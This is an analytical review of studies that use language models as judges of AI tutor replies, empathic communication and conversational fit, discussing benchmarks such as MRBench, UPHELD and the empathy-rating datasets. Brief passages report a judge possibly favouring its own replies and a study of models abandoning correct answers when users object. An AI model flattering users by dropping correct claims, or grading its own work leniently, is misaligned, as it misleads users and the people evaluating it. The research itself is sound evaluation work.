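*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, the dataset that most of this work uses. It contains 192 mathematics dialogues from two older collections, one in which real tutors teach primary-school pupils and one in which human tutors teach a language model playing the student. Each dialogue stops just after the student has made a mistake or become confused. MRBench pairs each dialogue with possible next replies from an expert human tutor, seven language models and sometimes a novice tutor, for a total of 1,596 replies.

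Four annotators labelled every reply on eight features, mostly as "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Four features concern the mistake: whether the tutor recognises it, says where it is, offers correct and relevant guidance, and makes clear what to do next. The other four are whether the reply gives away the answer, fits what the student said, encourages the student and sounds human. The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science and had trained on the codebook. The team didn't require teaching experience, reasoning that annotators needed only to follow school mathematics and judge as a user would. Where two people labelled the same dialogues, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.71.

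One dialogue from a later, larger version of the dataset shows how a reply can have some of the four features and lack others. A tube holds 105 grams of toothpaste. The father uses 3 grams per brushing, the mother 2 and the two children 1 each, and everyone brushes three times a day. The family uses 21 grams a day, so the tube lasts 5 days. The student, Luca, adds up the 7 grams but takes this as one person's daily use, multiplies it by the 4 family members and answers 3 days. He has counted the people twice and forgotten the three brushings.

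Here are five invented replies to Luca, labelled according to MRBench's definitions:

| Reply | Recognises the mistake | Locates it | Guides | Clear next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely clear working! How long would a 210-gram tube last?" | no | no | no | yes |
| "Not quite, Luca. These problems can be tricky." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Not quite. It goes wrong at '7 grams per day' and again at 7 × 4." | yes | yes | no | to some extent |
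| "Not quite. 7 grams covers all four of you for one brushing, so you use 21 a day and the tube lasts 5 days." | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Not quite. 7 grams covers all four of you for one brushing. How much is that in a day?" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All five replies are fluent and friendly. The fourth explains everything correctly but leaves Luca nothing to do. GPT-4 often replied like this in MRBench, giving away the answer in 47% of its replies. Annotators gave it a "yes" for guidance 76% of the time, but for a clear next step only 46% of the time. Expert human tutors got a "yes" 67% of the time for guidance and 76% for a clear next step.

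### The first test of a judge

Maurya and colleagues also tried two language models as judges. One was Prometheus2, an open model trained specifically to grade text. It scored each reply from 1 to 3 on each feature, and the team correlated its scores with the human labels for each tutor separately. Most of the correlations were negative. On mistake identification, the correlation was −0.01 for the expert tutors' replies and −0.67 for those of Phi-3, a small model. Only human-likeness had positive correlations for every tutor, and none was above 0.18. The other judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did no better.

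The team concluded that these judges were unreliable for teaching features, and later papers often repeat this. The negative correlations are weak evidence about Prometheus2's understanding of teaching, because a judge with no such understanding should produce correlations near zero, not −0.67. The prompt asked for a 1 when the answer was "yes" and a 3 when it was "no", so if the human labels were coded with "yes" as the highest number, agreement would appear as a negative correlation. Prometheus2 may also have defaulted to giving good replies high scores, contrary to the prompt.

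### The BEA 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the BEA workshop on language technology for education ran using an extended version of MRBench. More than 50 teams took part. They received 2,476 labelled replies to 300 dialogues, then had to label 1,547 replies to 191 new dialogues on the four features in the table above. The six organisers labelled much of the data themselves, including the test set. When all six labelled the same 83 replies, their Fleiss' kappa before discussion was 0.64.

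Strict scoring required the exact label. Lenient scoring merged "yes" with "to some extent", so a system only had to separate them from "no". The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On mistake identification, 74% of the test replies were labelled "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" is right 74% of the time. Its recall for "yes" is 1 and its precision is 0.74, which gives an F1 of 0.85 for that label. Its F1 for the other two labels is 0 because it never predicts them, so its macro-F1 over the three labels is only 0.28.

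The best strict macro-F1 ranged from 0.58 for guidance to 0.72 for mistake identification. With lenient scoring, the range was 0.79 to 0.92.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

*NeuralNexus at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Naeem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompted GPT-4o with definitions of the labels and, for each new reply, similar dialogues from the labelled data as examples. It scored 0.584 on mistake identification and came 37th of 44 teams. The same team had also trained a small classifier on top of a frozen text encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, which scored 0.583. The fifth-placed team fine-tuned an encoder of the same type, MPNet, instead of leaving it frozen, and reached 0.71 by combining several trained copies. So a model far smaller than GPT-4o could do much better once fine-tuned on these labels.

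Prompted systems did better on other features. A team called SG had an open model, Gemma-3-27B, write out the solution step by step and then grade the reply against a rubric. SG came second on guidance and fifth on mistake location, but 36th on mistake identification and 23rd on actionability, the task's name for a clear next step. An, Fu and colleagues, in *BLCU-ICALL at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, also found that prompting worked well for mistake location, where their entry won, and fine-tuning for mistake identification and actionability. The winner on mistake identification is harder to classify, because Kochmar and colleagues describe its method as zero-shot prompting, while Fan, Tan and Song, in *BJTU at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, call it prompt tuning, a term that often means training.

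Later tests on the same data fit this pattern. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 and Prometheus2 on the competition's test set. They also trained LoMTL, a single 2-billion-parameter model, to label all four features.

| Strict macro-F1 | Identification | Location | Guidance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Prometheus2, prompted | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
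| GPT-5, prompted | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| LoMTL, trained | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Best competition entry | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 beat every competition entry on guidance, but on mistake identification it was right only 67% of the time, less often than the program that always answers "yes". Prometheus2 was weak on all four features, but it had a higher macro-F1 than that program on each of them. This would be surprising if its judgements really tended to contradict the annotators'.

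The split probably arises because the features require different things of a judge. A judge must solve the problem to decide whether a hint is correct or whether the tutor has pointed to the right step, and large models do this well. Whether "Let's look at that again" counts as recognising a mistake depends more on the annotators' habits. A classifier can learn these habits from 2,476 examples, but a prompted model must infer them from a one-line definition.

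The competition also favoured trained systems because the same nine tutors had written the replies in the training and test sets. A separate track asked teams to identify which tutor had written each reply, and the best entry reached a macro-F1 of 0.97. If tutors are this easy to recognise by their style, a classifier could learn that Phi-3's replies are usually labelled "no" without learning much about teaching. This would help on the test set but not with a new tutor.

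### Judging tutors outside the training data

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, used both GPT-5 and LoMTL to rate other tutors, and their ratings differed sharply. For SocraticLM, a tutor that asks students leading questions, each judge gave only about 5% of replies a "yes" for mistake identification, but GPT-5 labelled 87% "no" and LoMTL labelled 88% "to some extent". Under lenient scoring, which counts "to some extent" as "yes", SocraticLM would therefore recognise the mistake in 13% of its replies according to GPT-5 and 94% according to LoMTL. The researchers read the replies and found that many were general questions unrelated to the student's mistake, which supports GPT-5's ratings.

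GPT-5 found a clear next step in 76% of its own replies, while LoMTL found one in only 20%. The researchers' reading of these replies favoured LoMTL. Many of them gave the full solution and the final answer, like the fourth reply to Luca. Petukhova and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 favours its own replies. It may also apply a loose standard for what counts as a next step, since it found one in 88% of a different tutor's replies.

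Ten students and professors in language technology also chose between pairs of replies. Rankings based on LoMTL's labels agreed with these choices at a kappa of 0.52, and rankings based on GPT-5's labels at 0.44. With only 105 comparisons, this difference is too small to settle which judge is better. The people agreed moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55.

### Where the errors fall

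There were four replies that no team in the competition labelled correctly, and the correct label for three of them was "to some extent". The published scores can also be used to estimate how well each winning entry did on individual labels. Lenient scoring treats "no" the same way strict scoring does, so the difference between an entry's strict and lenient scores shows how much it lost on the other two labels.

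| | Identification | Location | Guidance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test replies labelled "to some extent" | 9% | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Winner's F1 on "no" | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Winner's F1 on "to some extent" | about 0.4 | at most 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The middle label was the hardest for all four features. It was also the rarest, but macro-F1 gives it a third of the weight, so a system that never used it could not score above 0.67, even with every "yes" and "no" correct. On guidance, the winner also had more trouble recognising a plain "no", so some of the errors there probably reflect a real difficulty in judging hints.

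Gemini's answer to Luca was one of the four replies that no team labeled correctly. Gemini reminded him that everyone brushes three times a day but told him he had "correctly calculated the daily usage". If he follows this advice, he will multiply 28 by 3 and conclude that the tube lasts one day, which is further from the correct answer than his first attempt. The reference label was "to some extent" because Gemini caught one of the two errors. A judge has to find both errors itself to see that the reply is only partly right.

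The definition of "to some extent" was also unclear. MRBench's annotators were to use this label when the identification of the mistake was ambiguous or uncertain. The NeuralNexus prompt told GPT-4o to use it when the tutor sounds unsure, and the LoMTL prompt when the tutor recognises only part of the mistake. Gemini's reply sounds quite sure, so a "yes" from GPT-4o would have followed its instructions. Some of the apparent poor judgement of teaching therefore comes from disagreement about what the label means.

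Some reference labels are open to dispute. The hardest dialogue for the teams was about a family sharing 42 cookies, 63 sweets and 21 brownies equally among seven people. The student worked out 6, 9 and 3 each but rejected this, thinking that everyone had to get equal numbers of cookies, sweets and brownies. Llama-3.1-405B's reply explained that the question didn't require this and that the student's second solution was correct, yet its reference labels were "no" on all four features. Mistral's reply also said there was a misunderstanding but explained it less clearly, and it got a "yes" for mistake identification. A teacher could reasonably swap the two replies' labels for that feature.

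Errors also varied by tutor. The teams' labels differed from the reference labels for 37% of the expert human tutors' replies and 20% of GPT-4's. Anyone who uses such a judge to compare people with models would therefore get less reliable scores for the people.

### Judges tested on known outcomes

Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), in *SIT-Eval*, avoided disputed labels by creating dialogues in which the right label was known in advance. They worked with teaching specialists on 12 rules, such as not solving the problem for the student and asking for clarification when an answer is ambiguous. The test of the judge had four steps:

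1. A language model plays a student and acts out a randomly chosen situation, such as getting distracted or asking for the answer.
2. A second model plays the tutor, with instructions to follow the relevant rules in half the cases and break them in the other half.
3. Three human experts check a sample of 100 dialogues. They found fewer than 1% of the labelled items to be wrong.
4. The judge reads the dialogues and decides whether each reply followed each rule that applied.

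The judge made the right decision in 84.4% of 3,145 cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was almost perfect at judging whether tutors responded to emotion and avoided getting distracted, but scored 72% on whether they adapted explanations and 77% on whether they avoided revealing too much. It was more often too strict than too lenient.

This method can produce many examples of rare situations and show which rules a judge handles badly before anyone relies on that judge. But a tutor model told to break a rule may break it more obviously than a real tutor would. The rules also have no middle label, so the test leaves out the kind of reply that caused the most trouble in the BEA competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the student, the tutor and the judge, so the test could overstate how well it would judge other models' writing.

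Mussabayev and colleagues then used the judge to compare real tutors. With all 12 rules in their prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same dialogues, Claude still led, by 84% to 79%. Claude's lead therefore doesn't depend on it judging itself, though the size of the lead varies with the judge.

Other work from 2026 suggests that LLM judges still agree with people more closely on tone than on teaching. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), people who had tutored mathematics rated replies to students. The rank correlation between a model's scores and theirs was 0.79 for how caring a reply was and 0.54 for how useful it was. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) reported a Krippendorff's alpha between judge and humans of at least 0.94 on three features, but 0.79 on scaffolding (help that leaves the student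 some work to do) and actionability. In one example, the judge gave a tutor credit for asking a question that the tutor then answered itself. The judge's prompt included a rule for doubtful cases of giving away answers but not for doubtful cases of scaffolding, so a clearer rule might fix this.

Agreement figures in this field can also mislead when some codes are rare. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash matched human experts 89.8% of the time on 300 tutoring examples, but this figure means little without the frequency of each label. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human coders on real tutoring transcripts and found kappas from 0 to 1. The kappa of 0 was for a teaching move that almost none of the transcripts contained.

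The codebook in that last study also defines good teaching differently from MRBench. A tutor who points out an error directly gets a 0, and one who asks the student to explain their thinking gets a 1. In MRBench, a tutor should say where the mistake is. The third reply to Luca names both faulty steps, so it would get a "yes" for location in MRBench but a 0 under the other codebook. A judge that agreed perfectly with one set of coders would therefore disagree with the other.

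## Empathy and conversational fit: models compared with experts and other raters

A judge of AI tutors can check the arithmetic, but there is no comparable check for whether a reply to an upset person was empathic or whether an assistant's next turn suits the conversation. The only standard is what people think of the reply, and people often differ. Two large studies that compared LLM judges with human raters on such questions reached almost opposite conclusions.

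### Twenty-one features of empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, gathered ratings of 200 text conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and a person tries to help. They drew 50 conversations from each of four collections, and each collection had its own set of questions:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions on a five-point scale, only one of which is about empathy.
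- EPITOME, designed for replies to posts about mental health, has three questions on a three-point scale.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions on a seven-point scale, mostly about how understood, accepted or cared for the reply would make someone feel.
- Lend an Ear has six questions on a five-point scale about what the supporter did, including faults such as unsolicited advice.

That makes 21 features in all. The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They received a short overview and the same questions as everyone else, but not the practice rounds that communication researchers normally use. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the experts' agreement as a lower limit on the agreement experts could reach. The crowdworkers' ratings came mostly from the original collections, with one to eleven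 people rating each conversation. Three models also rated everything, but the main analysis uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings.

Because the answers are on scales, the study uses a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a near miss costs less than a wide one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of conversations that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

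Over the 21 features, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating (this is the figure in the paper's results table; its discussion gives 0.20). The model also tended to agree more with the experts on features where the experts agreed more with each other. Across features, the correlation between expert–expert kappa and expert–model kappa was 0.67, while the correlation between expert–expert kappa and expert–crowd kappa was 0.17.

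| Feature | Two experts | Model and experts' median | Crowd and experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
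| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

For the features in the top four rows, a rater can point to the words that justify the score, such as a piece of advice or a question. To score "Interpretations", a rater has to infer whether the reply communicates an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. "I understand, sometimes life gets hard" might count as understanding or as a way of avoiding the subject.

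The figure of 0.29 for interpretations is the median of three pairs of experts. Two of the experts agreed at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The pattern is similar for validating emotions, where the pairs agreed at 0.58, 0.39 and 0.25. Two of the experts apparently read the question the same way and the third read it differently, so they weren't all guessing. When two of three raters give the same score, their shared score is the median of the three, which probably explains how the model reached 0.59 on interpretations when the typical pair of experts reached only 0.29.

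Raters can still apply a code that requires inference reliably if they have practised it. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students trained in the coding scheme rated therapists' utterances on four dimensions of empathy. One dimension was also called interpretation, and here it had the highest agreement between model and humans (ICC 0.75). Agreement was lowest on emotional reactions (0.60) and reflection (0.66), the two dimensions on which the students agreed least with each other.

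The correlation of 0.67 is based on fewer than 21 independent cases. In Perceived Empathy, the experts' ratings of eight of the nine features overlap so much that each is largely predictable from the others, and the same is true of all three features in Empathetic Dialogues. Noise in the experts' ratings also produces some of the correlation, because it lowers everyone's agreement with them. But that noise affects the crowdworkers too, and their correlation is close to zero, so the model must share something with the experts that the crowdworkers lacked.

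Dismissing emotions is the clearest exception. The experts agreed moderately with one another, but the model hardly agreed with them. The supplement has results for all three models with two kinds of prompt, and none of the six kappas exceeds 0.14. A few conversations could change these values a lot if dismissive replies were rare in the sample, but models from three companies are unlikely to have all failed by chance. The failure is serious because dismissive replies are among those a developer of a support chatbot would most want to catch. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one marked it as dismissive and another as validating.

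### Level with the experts, or slightly behind

The comparison of 0.60 with 0.58 favours the model, which faced the pooled ratings of three experts while the experts faced each other one at a time. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose $k$ experts all agree with each other at $r$, and a new rater agrees with each of them at $r$ too. If kappa behaves like a correlation, the new rater's agreement with the experts' average is

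$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

With three experts and $r = 0.58$, this gives 0.68. The median is a little noisier than the average, so a fourth expert of the same quality would probably have scored around 0.66, compared with the model's 0.60.

The supplement also suggests this. It gives a second set of kappas for the same model and the same kind of prompt, mostly lower than those in the main table. These appear to be medians over the three separate pairings of the model with an expert. If so, they are the fair comparison. Gemini's median over the 21 features is then 0.53, and it falls below the experts on 12 features and above them on 8. By the same measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 0.52 and GPT-4o 0.40, so the main analysis also reports results for the best of the three models. *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), the university's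 summary from when the paper appeared in a journal, puts the models almost level with experts, which is about right for Gemini.

The model also received more guidance than the crowdworkers. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication, based on the researchers' reading of the literature, and three examples with the experts' scores. Parts of the guide closely resemble the test material. The guide's examples include someone who feels detached and is "just going through the motions", and someone too drained to do yoga. Both complaints appear, in very similar words, in a Lend an Ear conversation that the experts and the model rated. The crowdworkers had at most an hour of training. Some of the gap between 0.60 and 0.33 therefore comes from this difference in guidance. That is useful to anyone who wants to use a model as a judge, because writing a prompt is easier than training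 a crowd, but it isn't evidence that models understand empathy better than ordinary people do.

Agreement with experts is also different from agreement with the person who needed support. In the Perceived Empathy conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated how the reply made them feel. On the six features with such ratings, the median kappa with these people was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support-seekers and the crowd match because both gave generous scores, rather than because they judged the replies alike. The support-seekers did mostly use the top three points of a seven-point scale. Even so, a judge that reproduces the experts' ratings measures how well a reply follows the principles of good supportive communication, which may not match how the reply felt to the person who received it.

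In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), lay participants reliably judged that replies meeting the experts' criteria expressed more empathy. Crowd raters may have more trouble scoring single features on a scale than recognising a good reply.

### A harsher verdict from UPHELD

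*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) concludes that LLM judges are unreliable for conversation. The researchers work at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and used it to hire professional writers for their dataset, UPHELD. The writers scripted conversations between a user and an assistant about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. The researchers then hid each scripted assistant turn and had a language model write a replacement. As controls, they included a reworded version of the scripted turn and a random reply from elsewhere.

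Five annotators, also freelancers, then saw the conversation so far, the scripted turn and the replacement, without being told which was which. They answered three questions:

1. Do the two turns have the same content? (1 to 5)
2. Do they have the same style? (1, 3 or 5)
3. Is the replacement a reasonable way to continue? (yes or no)

In one conversation, a pupil asks how much money Janet has if she starts with five dollars, spends three and gets a dollar fifty back. The scripted turn gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain. The model's reply reaches the same answer in three steps. One annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style.

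The annotators' average kappa was 0.33. Subasic and colleagues then compared their ratings with a dozen automatic measures. Some count shared words. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculate how close the two turns are. The LLM judges came in four versions: a yes/no answer or a score from 1 to 5, each with or without an explanation. The researchers repeated the comparison on two other datasets, one of chatbot answers that people had voted on (LLM Arena) and one of people chatting about set topics (Topical-Chat). These are the correlations with the human ratings of content:

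| Measure | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Judge, yes/no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Mixture: linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mixture: support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Mixture: random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

On UPHELD, the best LLM judge performs much worse than plain embedding similarity, which takes much less compute. The best judge does better than embedding similarity on Topical-Chat, so calling LLM judges "unreliable" is too broad, even on these figures.

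The bottom three rows show what Subasic and colleagues call a mixture of judges, most of which are the simple text measures rather than language models. The researchers train a statistical model to predict the human rating of each reply from its scores on all the individual measures. Linear regression multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts replies by a series of cut-offs, such as whether the embedding similarity is above some value and then whether the word overlap is below another.

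The random forest did best on UPHELD and worst elsewhere, with 0.23 and 0.32 for content and 0.04 and 0.22 for style, most likely because its cut-offs suit only the data it learned them from. If similarity scores are generally higher in another dataset, because the replies are longer or models wrote both texts, a cut-off that separated good from bad in UPHELD will be too low. A linear regression is less affected because it still gives a more similar reply a higher score, whatever the general level of similarity.

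The controls may have made this worse. A forest can learn to recognise random replies, which nearly always deserve the lowest scores, and reworded ones, which nearly always deserve the highest, but the other datasets contain neither. The results for reasonableness fit this explanation. People called over 80% of every model's replies reasonable, and only the random replies scored worse. The forest's correlation on this question was 0.52, while no other measure got above 0.17, but it fell to 0.18 and 0.04 on the other datasets.

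The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of UPHELD. The dataset most plausibly contains 800 scripted conversations with about 9,000 turns, and 30,715 candidate replies, each labelled by five annotators. That would produce 153,575 labels, almost exactly the 153,578 that the paper reports. On this reading, the abstract's "30,000+ expert-generated dialogue turns" must be the candidate replies, most of which were written by models. The paper also reports 9,203 turns in total, but its average of 11.29 turns per conversation implies 9,032, so the digits in the total are probably in the wrong order.

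The metric tests used a subset of "756 label sets" and 4,777 utterances, with 6.3 pairs of turns on average. Since 756 times 6.3 is close to 4,777, the 756 are probably conversations and the 4,777 are pairs of turns. But that is more pairs than all 800 conversations should contain at their stated average. An appendix table lists 53 conversations and 36,873 comparisons, which matches none of these figures but is presumably the source of the 36,000 annotations in the abstract. These discrepancies don't change the correlations, but they make it hard to say how much data the correlations are based on.

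### Did the judges get the same task?

The "expert human judgment" mentioned in the abstract came from freelancers who had completed a paid trial; the expertise was in writing the conversations. For the first two questions, the annotators rated how closely a reply resembled one particular script rather than its overall quality, so a helpful reply that took another direction got a low score. In one example, a user wants a personal trainer who is free on Thursdays. The script names two trainers, while the model asks where the user lives. The annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content. Embedding similarity measures almost exactly this kind of closeness, so it has a natural advantage on these questions.

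Subasic and colleagues argue that their conversations have a fairly well-defined right answer. To test this, they had GPT-4o write two replies to the same turn and then judge whether their content was similar. It judged them similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This shows that GPT-4o is consistent with itself, but not that a person's reply is worse when it differs from the expected answer.

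The paper calls its judges reference-free, but all four prompts in its appendix include the scripted turn. The prompts for a score from 1 to 5 ask whether the reply conveys the same information, or gives the same response, as the script. The annotators had a further rule that a reply containing everything in the script but in more words could score 3 at most. A judge that gave the worked solution to Janet's problem a 5 would therefore have followed its prompt correctly and still been marked down for disagreeing with the annotators.

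None of the four prompts mentions style, yet the paper also compares the judges' answers with the style ratings. In one version of the yes/no prompt, the judge instead decides whether the "continuation" seems natural and human, but the continuation there is the scripted turn, which a human wrote. We can learn very little about LLM judges from the correlation of 0.23 between those answers and the content ratings.

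Subasic and colleagues also gave the judges the annotators' instructions, and report slightly lower correlations than with their own prompts: 0.36 against 0.40 for content, 0.21 against 0.24 for style, and 0.08 against 0.12 for reasonableness. This counts against the idea that the judges did poorly because their questions differed from the annotators', especially for style, where the correlation stayed low even when the judges were given the right question.

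For content the comparison is less clear. The human instructions gave the same result as the yes/no prompt, 0.40, but they ask for a score from 1 to 5. They seem to have helped compared with the two prompts that also asked for such a score, which reached only 0.26 and 0.28. The instructions were also written for people using a spreadsheet, with advice to read both turns aloud, so they may not be the best way to explain the task to a model.

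The coefficients aren't fully comparable either. The paper uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation for numerical measures and point-biserial correlation for yes/no answers. A yes/no answer can't correlate perfectly with a graded rating. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8, even for a judge that says yes to exactly the better half of the replies. The gap between 0.40 and 0.58 is therefore somewhat exaggerated. The results show only that these judges, with these prompts, were poor at predicting how closely freelancers would think a reply matched a script, which is a narrower claim than the paper's wording suggests.

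### Judges agree more with people who agree with each other

The two studies reach opposite conclusions but share one result. In UPHELD, the judges matched the annotators' most common label much more often when the annotators were unanimous, which they were for about a quarter of the replies.

| Annotators who chose the most common label | Judge, 1 to 5 | Judge, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
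| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The correlations also rise, more so for the yes/no judge than for the text measures. Over all replies, the yes/no judge, ROUGE-L (a measure of shared word sequences) and BERTScore (which compares words by their embeddings) each correlate at 0.33 with the content ratings in this analysis. On replies where the raters were unanimous, the correlation is 0.83 for the judge, 0.68 for ROUGE-L and 0.65 for BERTScore. The analysis leaves out embedding similarity, the strongest single measure, so it doesn't show which measure is best. But it does suggest that much of the judge's poor performance comes from replies on which people disagreed.

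The pattern has two possible explanations. Replies that are hard for people to rate may also be hard for the judge. Or the label may be less trustworthy when people are split, so that even a perfect judge would often miss it. If two annotators say 2 and the others say 1, 3 and 4, the "correct" answer is 2 even though three of the five annotators chose another score. Replies with unanimous ratings are also likely to include many of the random and reworded controls, which are easy for everyone to rate.

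He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, worked out how to separate a judge's performance from this effect. Their data are ratings of software material, such as code summaries and the notes programmers attach to a change, but the method applies to any ratings. Their baseline is how well each held-out human agrees with the median of the others. On how well a note explains the reason for a change, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, which was higher than the 0.69 between two people but lower than the held-out humans' 0.78. Over all items, the best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the held-out humans on every criterion, though for readability the gap was within the margin of error.

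Sorting items by how much people disagree also makes a model look misleadingly good next to human raters. On the most disputed code summaries, the raters' agreement with each other was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo agreed with their pooled label at 0.41 to 0.45. The raters' agreement was so low because the researchers picked the summaries on which they disagreed, so any judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection will look better by comparison. To test this, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and let the other two raters' labels determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human appeared to beat the raters by 0.48 on one set and 0.39 on another, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30.

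Items on which all the human raters agree are more informative, because a judge's errors there are hard to attribute to disagreement among people. In UPHELD, the 1-to-5 judge still missed more than a third of the unanimous labels. He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several model calls on the software data. Where all three people had given a summary the same score for content, these judges' agreement with that score ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Disagreement among people therefore explains only part of the judges' errors, and newer models still make errors that it doesn't explain.

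### A low human figure: competence or a poor code?

When experts agree closely with each other and a judge agrees with them equally well, it is fair to conclude that the judge performs as well as can be expected. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether replies from AI models showed a particular, defined fault. Pairs of annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with the annotators at 0.71. Both figures are good, so the judge and the annotators must largely have been identifying the same thing.

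When experts agree little with each other, a judge that matches their level of agreement is much harder to interpret. Expertise alone doesn't prevent low agreement, since psychiatrists also disagree about suicide-risk conversations. The experts may be careless, they may each apply the code consistently but understand it differently, or the codebook may make a distinction that isn't present in the conversations. A judge could get the same kappa in all three cases, but its labels would be useful in only some of them.

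Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied endorsement, which they define as agreeing with the user's account of who is to blame or what caused the trouble. This matters for chatbots that people turn to in distress. A reply can comfort someone without endorsing their account. Two raters from a professional counselling programme coded 60 replies. They agreed at 0.80 on whether the reply soothed the user, 0.69 on whether it offered another way of seeing the situation, and 0.40 on endorsement. Two LLM judges agreed with the average of the two raters at 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement.

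Chi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the judges outperformed the experts, since only the judges were compared with an average. By the formula above, a third rater of the same kind would reach about 0.48 against the average of two, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference. But with only 60 replies, the experts' true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, rather than the 0.40 observed. If it were 0.60, a third rater would reach about 0.67, and the judges' result would be unremarkable. The researchers had also chosen the replies to include many that one of the judges rated high on endorsement and many that it rated low, which tends to raise agreement.

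The study's better evidence that endorsement is a usable code comes from the replies on which both counselling raters agreed. Lay people using a simplified rubric found only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both raters had marked. They rated the friend-like replies, which contained more endorsement, as no more or less helpful than the therapist-like ones. Testing the LLM judges only on cases where both experts agreed would be more convincing than reporting another kappa.

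Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, did run such a check, and it shows that a matching kappa can be misleading. They studied how models respond when a user objects to a correct or reasonable answer. For example, a model might apologise and then either repeat the answer or drop it. They put 2,310 scripted objections to each of 14 models and had Llama 3.3 70B code the 32,340 replies. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first's labels.

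| Code | Judge and first expert, kappa | Two experts, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit apology | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Whose authority the reply relies on | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Social response to the objection | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Kind of support offered | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| What happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On two of the codes, the judge agreed with the first expert clearly more than the second expert did. The samples differ, which may explain this, but the wording of the codebook in the judge's prompt may also have been closer to the first expert's way of thinking.

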